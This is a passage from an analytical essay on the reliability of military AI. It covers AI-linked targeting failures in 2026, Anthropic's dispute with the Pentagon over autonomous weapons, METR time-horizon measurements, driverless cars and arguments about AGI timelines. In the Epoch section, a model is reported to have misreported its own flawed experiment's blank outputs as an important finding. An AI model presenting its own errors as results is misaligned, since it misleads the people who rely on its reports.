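A supporter of military AI could reply that the safeguards worked, since people found the error before anyone boarded. How reassuring this is depends on why officials took a second look, which the published accounts don't explain. They may have been following a rule that the original intelligence be checked before every boarding, which would be a real safeguard, though a late one, or one officer may just have been curious, which would be luck. Either way, if the report had been labeled as written with AI's help, commanders could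 have questioned it before aircraft took off.

Shen Yi of Fudan University told the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that China and the United States need ways to stop a technical failure from becoming a security crisis, and that they could build these without sharing algorithms or military models. A state newspaper has an interest in publicizing an American blunder, but the suggestion is sensible even for people who expect AI to improve, because a hotline, for example, would also help with human errors.

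### The missed note about a school in Minab

The second failure came in late February 2026, at the start of the war, when a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. American investigators thought early on that their own forces were probably responsible. The Decoder summarizes a later Los Angeles Times report on the investigation's findings.

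The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected its entry, and the military still listed it as a naval site when the war began. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

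Bad data was therefore the main known cause. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. GAO described long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and an automated replacement is years behind schedule. During American operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

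It is unknown whether an AI model made an error. Claude and Maven were suggesting targets that day, but The Decoder's account doesn't establish that they suggested the school. Even if they did, the failure would differ from the one involving the ship. A model that takes "naval facility" from an official database and suggests a naval facility has reproduced its source correctly, and a hallucination test would count its answer as right. Someone would have to check the record against the outside world to find the mistake. A better language model would help only if it had access to newer information and instructions to look for conflicts.

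The evidence of human error is clearer. Commanders must distinguish military from civilian targets, and reviewers repeatedly left the building's entry unchanged. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

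The Decoder also reports that Shanahan, who went from Project Maven to become the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, responded that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Unlike his doubts about language models in nuclear command, this complaint was mainly about people and institutions, and would apply even if the models were perfect.

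Time pressure may have made the bad record harder to catch, but it did not create the record, which the military had more than six years to fix. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 entries in a target database is dangerously out of date and that a careful review takes two hours per target. A staff that prepares 50 targets a day would include a bad one about every four days, and its targets would need 100 hours of review a day, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. A system that suggests 1,000 targets a day would include about five bad ones a day, and its suggestions would need 2,000 hours of review, or 250 people. Planners can review many targets before a war, but when suggestions come faster, keeping the same level of care requires more reviewers or faster ones. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal had already warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions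 were underfunded.

Armies have made this mistake without language models. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. It is quite possible, then, that a slower campaign planned entirely by people would also have hit the school. This makes Minab weaker evidence that AI models are unreliable, but it better supports the skeptics' warning that real-world data goes out of date. Craig Martell gave that warning about training data in 2023, and it applies equally to the records a model reads after training.

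Unlike the skeptics, some targeting experts want more AI. Software could compare every entry with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine. This is a promising use for an imperfect system, because wrongly flagging a real naval base would waste an hour of someone's time, while detecting a playground could prevent a strike on a school. The check would work best if a flag stopped the strike until someone had resolved it, since adding the flag to a long list of unread notes would repeat the failure of 2019.

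### The demand for investigations

In September 2026, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations of both cases by inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within. Their letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographic data at Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure. The letter treats the AI platform's involvement in selecting the school at Minab as a reported fact, while The Decoder's account leaves it open.

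The senators also asked whether other significant failures of AI targeting had gone undisclosed. The answer could matter more than further detail about the two known cases, which became public because somebody talked to reporters or because the damage was too great to hide. Errors that people caught quietly or never noticed would not appear in the news.

The senators' letter goes too far in one demand, that standards be strict enough to keep every AI-generated error out of distributed intelligence reports. No agency keeps all errors out of reports written by people, and an analyst who took the demand literally would have to stop using AI or stop sending reports. Requiring analysts to disclose AI's role and attach the original sources would be more practical, and it would have exposed the weak point in the ship report sooner.

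At a congressional hearing on September 16, some witnesses doubted that a human check is enough. They warned that AI recommendations shorten the time in which people can intervene, so formal human approval may not amount to real control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics see the same problem in systems that only recommend targets as in weapons that fire by themselves. Both 2026 cases fit this concern to some extent, since people remained formally responsible for every decision. But the analyst skipped a check and the reviewers of the school had years to make one, and the known facts do not show that a person lacked the time to check in either case.

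### Why Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons

While Claude was helping to plan operations, its maker, Anthropic, was arguing with the Pentagon about fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use of the models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for these weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on February 26, two days before the war began, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

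Amodei objected that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He did not object to military AI in general. He wrote that the armed forces and intelligence agencies already used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make frontier systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

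His second reason might remain even if the weapons became more reliable. He wrote that without proper oversight, such weapons can't be counted on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. A drone might identify soldiers correctly in 99.99% of cases and still attack a group that was trying to surrender. An engineer could call that another recognition error, but a commander might see it as a failure to understand the mission's purpose. Under Anthropic's position, both the model and the rules and controls around it therefore need to improve.

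Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because it threatens basic liberties, a danger that a more accurate model would make worse. He opposed autonomous weapons mostly because of the current state of the technology. That objection could no longer apply if the models and guardrails became good enough, though he didn't say how good they would have to be.

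The missing threshold is the main weakness of Amodei's argument. TechCentral.ie quotes a further statement in which he said that using current models in this way "would endanger America's warfighters and civilians," but he gave no error rate for Claude in any weapon and described no test it had failed. Outsiders have to take his word, as they do with most statements from AI companies. There is reason to give it some weight, since a company knows its own product's faults and rarely advertises them to a large customer. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* puts the contract at stake at $200 million. However, the refusal also brought some benefits. TechCentral.ie reports that Claude surged in popularity with consumers during the dispute, although nobody has shown that Anthropic expected this.

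Amodei is an awkward ally for skeptics who think AGI is far away. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, though he said it might take much longer. Alarm about very powerful AI is common among his staff, which suggests they don't think the technology is stuck. One Anthropic employee said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times. Yet the company made the readiness claim in terms that Missy Cummings or Vincent Carchidi could have used.

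Amodei's February statement contains no forecast about AGI. He judged that the systems of early 2026 made too many errors for one very demanding job, which is compatible with his expectation that later systems would be far more capable. His offer of joint research suggests that he thought reliability could improve with work. Quoting him on autonomous weapons as evidence that AGI is distant would therefore use his words to support a conclusion he doesn't hold. His example shows that an informed person can fully accept the skeptics' claim about readiness and reject their claim about timelines, though it doesn't prove that short timelines are right.

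Anthropic's exception, which applies when a machine makes the final decision to attack, would not have prevented either of the failures reported in 2026. A person asked about the ship's manifest, others ordered the interception, and commanders were responsible for the targets in Iran. All of this falls under uses that Amodei supported, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. A chatbot's false claim can do damage much earlier than the final decision to attack, when someone decides which ship to board.

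### The Pentagon's response and the court rulings

By Amodei's account, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems if Anthropic kept its exceptions. It also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk," a term previously reserved for foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

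The demand that suppliers allow any lawful use rests on a serious argument. Elected governments, not their suppliers, decide how to fight wars, and a commander can't plan around software whose maker might object to a mission. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But a use can be lawful and still be beyond what a product can safely do. A company that makes car engines may refuse to supply one for an airplane, even though flying is legal, because it knows how the engine fails.

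The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should judge whether the technology is ready. The Pentagon could say that its tests and reviews exist for this purpose, but that answer is weaker because its rules on autonomous weapons set no maximum error rate and it is shrinking the office that tests weapons. Anthropic's answer also has a problem, since a private company would be making a judgment that affects national defense without publishing its evidence. If the two had agreed on a test and could both see the results, neither would have needed to trust the other as much.

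The Pentagon carried out its threat and applied the label, which benefited other suppliers. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April 2026, generals and investors were calling small AI companies that had previously attracted little attention. If one supplier refuses to let its model be used in a weapon, the military can therefore still use another company's AI. If the replacement is less reliable, the weapon could be more dangerous than it would have been with Claude. This is a real drawback of refusing, but it's also a reason to set one standard for every supplier.

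Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in court, and on August 27, 2026, US District Judge Rita Lin ruled the label unlawful. She found it "arbitrary and capricious" and called it retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, according to Isenberg (2026), in *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*. But in early September, Pentagon official Emil Michael said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

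On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the label, and one judge dissented, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Appeals from Lin's court in San Francisco go to a different circuit, so this was a separate case and not a review of her decision. The September ruling left Anthropic shut out of military contracts and considering its options. The reported grounds for both rulings concern the government's treatment of the company, so neither ruling is evidence of how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

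## Whether reliability improves as fast as capability

Dario Amodei judged the models of early 2026 too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. How long that judgment holds depends on how quickly errors become less frequent, which is separate from how quickly AI takes on harder work. In March 2025 the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, but only about half the time. By November 2026 they could complete tasks that take more than a day, but still only about half the time, and an army would rarely give a job to a system that fails that often.

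### How errors compound

An AI agent does a long job in steps, such as opening a file, running a search or writing a paragraph. Suppose each step goes right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake spoils the job. The chance of getting through n steps is then

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. If p is the success rate per step, the agent's chance of finishing drops to one half at about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Making errors ten times rarer therefore lets the agent do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

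Skeptics can use this arithmetic to explain why a model that answers single questions well may still be a poor staff officer. But by the same arithmetic, models could not have moved from hour-long tasks to day-long ones without making fewer mistakes per step or correcting more of them, so the growing length of the tasks is a sign of growing reliability, at least in that kind of work.

Correcting errors can matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, then notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, ends up with 99.9% right. This is fairly easy in programming, because faulty code often crashes or fails a test. The chatbot that misdescribed a Chinese ship's cargo got no such signal, and when the analyst used AI a second time, it improved the formatting but kept the error.

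### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of this growth come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve in which the model's success rate falls as the human time rises, and finds the task length at which that rate is 50% or 80%.

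The hours measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project would often be quicker.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its older set was no longer hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 older tasks took people eight hours or more, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable (METR, 2026).

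Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%, about a fifth as long in the original results of Kwa and colleagues. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In six months, the best 50% horizon had grown about sixfold and the 80% horizon only two and a half times. A skeptic would expect this pattern if capability were improving faster than reliability.

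The comparison is weak, though. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between, and in March it corrected a mistake in its analysis. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the 50% horizon would have grown no faster than the 80% one. METR considers the two trends very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them.

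Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought that was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, although METR measured it on different tasks.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the true value of the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This matters less for forecasting than it seems, because horizons grow by that factor in about four months at the current pace.

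### Ord's constant failure rate

METR publishes no horizon for 99% success, let alone for the five nines that Craig Martell wanted. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a way to estimate them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model explained METR's early data well. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

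success = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability p is

t = h · log₂(1/p)

With h = 27 hours, the formula gives task lengths of 8.7 hours at 80% success, 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%. By this formula, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a programmer three working days would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take less than half an hour.

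The gap would close fairly soon if the current pace continued. For the 99% horizon to reach 27 hours, h has to grow by a factor of 69, or about 6.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until about September 2028. Each additional nine of reliability would require another tenfold increase in h, or 3.3 doublings, which would take about a year. AI would therefore reach 99.999% reliability on 27-hour tasks in late 2031.

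Martell's own example, working out how to set up a piece of equipment, is a much shorter task. If it would take a person ten minutes, the formula puts five nines about 31 months away, in the summer of 2029. These dates support Martell's caution about the models of 2023, but they also count against the view that such reliability is generations away.

### How well the model fits

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's formula predicts. The formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a fifth. For GPT-5 it predicts 44 minutes, and METR measured 25. The analyst Gus Hamilton examined the data with a more flexible formula, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* Ord accepted that agents' failure rate probably falls during a task rather than staying constant. Agents therefore do better than the simple formula predicts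 on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Military buyers mostly need agents for the shorter tasks, where high success rates are within reach, so the correction lowers the reliability they can expect.

The early failures probably occur partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5's chance of success had been about 50% on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about one task in 30. When engineers pool tasks like these, the agent fails early on those it can't do, so the tasks still running are mostly ones it can do.

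This is partly good news for an army. GPT-5 looks unreliable when averaged over all its two-hour tasks, but it may have been quite dependable on a third of them. A buyer who could identify that third beforehand would have a far more reliable tool than the average implies. However, six successes in a row are weak evidence, because by the usual 95% standard they rule out only failure rates above about 39%.

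Hamilton's formula adds one number, k, that controls how the failure rate changes during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

When k = 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, failures are more likely early in a task. GPT-5's two horizons imply a k of about ⅔. The table uses that value with the 27-hour horizon, on the assumption that k stays fixed while h doubles every 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Horizon if k = 1 | Wait until it reaches 27 hours | Horizon if k = ⅔ | Wait until it reaches 27 hours |
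|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 months | 4.9 hours | 9 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months | 2.8 minutes | 33 months |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 months | 5 seconds | 51 months |

Each extra nine of reliability now takes about 18 months instead of 12. Five nines on Martell's ten-minute question would take about five years, double the earlier estimate. A modest change in the formula, easily consistent with the data, therefore moves the dates by years. The shortest horizons in the table also mean little, because hardly any job worth giving to an agent takes a person only five seconds.

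METR gives practical reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result, as they do on other benchmarks when scores are nearly perfect.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

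Fithian's result implies that splitting an agent's job into smaller parts makes it more reliable only if somebody checks the work between parts. If a 3-minute task is nearly as hard for a model as a 30-minute one, splitting a half-hour job into ten parts barely raises the success rate on each part and gives the model ten chances to fail.

### Work that is harder to check

Unlike much military staff work, METR's tasks are clearly specified and can be graded by a program. METR's November update also included some work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing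 evaluations, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. In October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By Ord's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task 93% of the time. Everyday research at OpenAI is evidently much harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length.

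Progress on that work also looks slower. When the rates are converted with Ord's formula, the 50% horizon rises from about 1.4 hours in March to 2.7 hours in October for the shorter tasks, and from about 2 to 4 hours for the longer ones. Both imply a doubling about every seven and a half months, half METR's pace. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign. If they gave better assistants harder work, as people tend to do, the figures understate the improvement.

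Success rates also differ widely between jobs, which the average doesn't show. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A commander told only that AI agents succeed about half the time would misjudge their reliability at both jobs.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) makes the strongest use of such data against METR-based forecasts. It compares the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at 80% success with the length METR's tests would probably show for the same models, and finds METR's figure 33 times as long. The comparison is an estimate, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from scores on other benchmarks. Critics have also replied that Anthropic's agents may be well ahead of OpenAI's, and that some assigned tasks may be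 impossible. Impossible tasks matter more at high success targets, because if a fifth of the tasks had no solution, agents could still reach 50% but could not exceed 80%. A gap of 33 times is still too wide for these objections to explain easily, and a military buyer should expect a model's performance on headquarters work to be closer to OpenAI's figures than to METR's.

### Tests of reliability itself

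Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task. Both average 80%. But if each agent repeats every task five times, the first still gets 80 tasks right every time, while the second gets only about 33 of the 100 right every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). People can also learn which tasks the first agent fails and avoid using it for them.

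The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy. Its measures cover consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, how predictable failures are and how much harm they do. The study found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which is the most direct evidence for the skeptics' view that the two advance at different speeds. It dates from February 2026, before the leading models of that autumn, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

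Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested newer models on its own employees' work. In October, it gave 11 tasks to six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

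*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a 65% score as a failed task because a manager would have rejected or revised all of the work. Errors also compound across a task's requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

One of Astra's mistakes would have been easy to miss, because its report contained real data and a plausible conclusion. Astra had planned a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly finds that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably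 also harder for a busy officer to catch.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with two new leading models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference in usable work that a buyer would have missed by comparing their roughly equal scores on Epoch's benchmark index.

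The result "none on any task" partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. As long as Epoch removes the tasks that models master, only those they fail will remain. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's score also rose by 17 points between two versions released within months of each other, while Astra's didn't move. Reliability on this work can evidently improve fast, but it doesn't always improve when a new version gets better benchmark scores.

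### The long road to driverless cars

Self-driving cars have gone further than any other machine-learning product from impressive demonstrations to unsupervised use where mistakes kill. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course without drivers in a DARPA race. Google began its project, now called Waymo, in 2009, and in 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in a sunny, suburban part of the Phoenix area. Getting from 98% of the steering to all of the driving in that one area had taken 25 years.

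Rare situations account for much of the delay. If a car can meet 1,000 kinds of surprise, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each kind occurs about once in a million miles, then the car meets some surprise about every 1,000 miles. Engineers who solve 100 of these kinds eliminate only 10% of the surprises. Early progress is quick because a few common situations make up most driving, and it slows once only the rare ones remain.

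With continued work, self-driving cars did eventually become more reliable. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 18 for every 100 that people would have had. This is an improvement of only about three quarters of a nine, because people already rarely crash on any given mile.

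The record is also just long enough to support some conclusion about deaths. The United States has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Very few military systems will ever build up that much evidence.

Waymo's cars still fail in ways that few human drivers would. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a number of them stopped in the street. Waymo explained that its cars could cross junctions with dark signals but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. In November 2026, according to Fortune, several cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's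 driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and its service on city streets continued.

The power cut is the more instructive of the two failures because it hit many cars at once. Each request for help was harmless, and Waymo could have handled any of them on an ordinary day. A crash rate averaged over 270 million mostly normal miles can't show a weakness that appears only when the whole fleet has the same problem at once. The formula pⁿ doesn't account for this weakness either, because it treats failures as independent.

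### From city streets to battlefields

The history of self-driving cars gives skeptics a good argument that a successful demonstration doesn't mean a system is nearly ready for use. In 1995 a car did 98% of its own steering, but it took another 25 years for cars to drive without a human. A target recognizer that succeeds in a well-run exercise could be just as far from being ready for combat. The argument is strongest for weapons and vehicles, because their rare failures appear only in the physical world, often one at a time.

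The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker for work that armies can rehearse on a computer. Engineers can't stage a million real road hazards, such as a mattress falling off a truck, to test a car, but they can run an agent through a million invented supply problems, provided that a program can check the answers. METR's time horizons have grown fastest in this kind of work. The history of self-driving cars therefore doesn't show that planning fuel deliveries must also take 25 years to become reliable.

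Waymo also had advantages that a weapon in combat would lack. Its cars drive the same mapped streets every day, can call remote staff, and can usually stop when they can't handle a situation. In combat, jamming would block contact with the staff, and a vehicle that stops under fire becomes an easy target. Nobody was trying to cause the failures of 2025 and 2026. An enemy who learned that dark traffic signals or construction closures could cause such failures would disable the signals or set up fake closures.

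Armies also have less real-world experience to learn from than driverless car companies do. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a problem that affects one ride in a million turns up about every two weeks, and engineers can then correct the whole fleet. An army at peace has no comparable supply of real cases. Ukraine's drone makers come closer, but their enemy changes its methods in response to their drones, a problem Waymo doesn't face.

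Some of the record of self-driving cars counts against the skeptics. Waymo's cars make mistakes that no sober driver would make, but they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A list of strange failures, however long, therefore doesn't show that a machine is more dangerous than the person it replaces. In some military jobs, the comparison may favor the machine even sooner than it did on city streets. Getting stuck on one trip in 50 would ruin a taxi company, but on a road under artillery fire, an uncrewed supply truck with that failure rate could be a better choice than a reliable truck with two soldiers in the cab.

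## Whether unreliability today is evidence about when AGI will arrive

Whether an uncrewed truck is reliable enough for a road under fire is a question about readiness. Some skeptics go further and conclude from AI's failures that AGI is many years away. They seldom write the argument out, but it needs three premises:

1. AGI has to be reliable.
2. Current AI systems are not reliable.
3. The cause lies in the method that engineers use to build them, and nobody will remove it soon.

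If all three are true, AGI is not close. But "reliable" has to mean the same thing in all three, and often it doesn't. AGI only has to match people, and people make mistakes at every kind of intellectual task. Soldiers in the Project Maven comparison misidentified about one tank in six. AGI therefore only has to be about as reliable as a competent person, which doesn't require five nines at everything. A skeptic who shows that a model falls short of five nines has shown that it is unfit for some weapons, but this has no bearing on AGI.

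The argument is better when both premises use the human standard of reliability. AGI does have to be about as reliable as people, because a system that keeps ruining a week's work can't do the job of someone who doesn't. Current systems often aren't that reliable. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met Epoch's staff standard on any task.

These two premises still don't show when AGI will arrive, because reliable machines start out unreliable. In 2024 a skeptic could have correctly said that AGI must be able to plan and that language models planned badly, especially when researchers disguised the names in a problem. Within two years, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a leading classical planner on such problems. The timeline claim therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that the cause of the unreliability lies in the method and will last.

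### Whether the method is the limit

Vincent Carchidi and Gary Marcus make the best case that unreliability today is evidence about when AGI will arrive. Carchidi quotes a 2018 paper in which Marcus wrote that it is fairly easy to make a deep-learning system work in a limited set of circumstances, but quite difficult to guarantee that it will work on novel data. Developers have since trained far larger networks on far more text, but they still can't guarantee this. Carchidi also cites a 2024 review by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, who found no established theory of how deep-learning models generalize. Without one, engineers find failures by trial and error and can't tell when they have found the last one. Carchidi sees no indication that current research on language models is heading toward the reliability that safety-critical work needs.

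AI developers have mostly treated unreliability as a temporary defect, and some of their forecasts have been wrong. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. Carchidi reports that in April 2025 Suleyman was describing them as a source of creativity. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, called hallucination a near-term problem in September 2023, and in November 2025 he was still warning people not to trust AI's output blindly. If developers, who know these systems best, keep misjudging how long the problem will take to fix, outsiders have some reason to think it is fundamental.

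The effects of a permanent cause can still become rarer, which weakens this case. Cosmic rays still sometimes flip bits in computer memory, but engineers added codes that detect and correct the errors, and banks now rely on that memory. Language models still learn by predicting text, which was the original source of their hallucinations, but when the best of them fails to give the right answer, it now gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. Suleyman was right that hallucinations would become rarer, though he got the date wrong.

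"The method" has also changed since 2018. Marcus was writing mainly about networks that learned from labeled examples. Systems in 2026 also learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, and they search the web, run programs and reason at length before they answer. Some of these combinations resemble the hybrid of networks and explicit rules that Carchidi wants the government to fund. JASON wrote in 2017 that deep learning would probably become a building block in more complicated hybrid systems. Someone can therefore agree that machine learning alone will never be reliable enough and still expect AGI soon, because engineers may add the missing parts quickly.

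Carchidi compares hybrid AI today to neural networks before their heyday, when they were a long shot that only a small group of researchers believed in. He means this as a reason to be patient with hybrids, but the same history is also a reason to doubt forecasts that AGI is far off, because a limit that had lasted for decades disappeared in a few years. As JASON recounted, neural networks were decades old when, around 2010, faster processors and large sets of labeled data gave them broad successes that nobody had foreseen.

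The evidence therefore supports Carchidi's point that machine learning still doesn't provide guarantees. It doesn't support the claim that error rates will stay too high for AGI, and Carchidi doesn't make that claim.

### How checking turns unreliable attempts into reliable results

An unreliable system can produce reliable results if somebody can check its work. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognizes a right answer whenever one appears. The chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts is

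1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The model still fails 19 times in 20, but the checker discards the failures, so the user never sees them.

A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that the first answer it accepts is right is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95f)

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Chance that the first accepted answer is right |
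|---|---|
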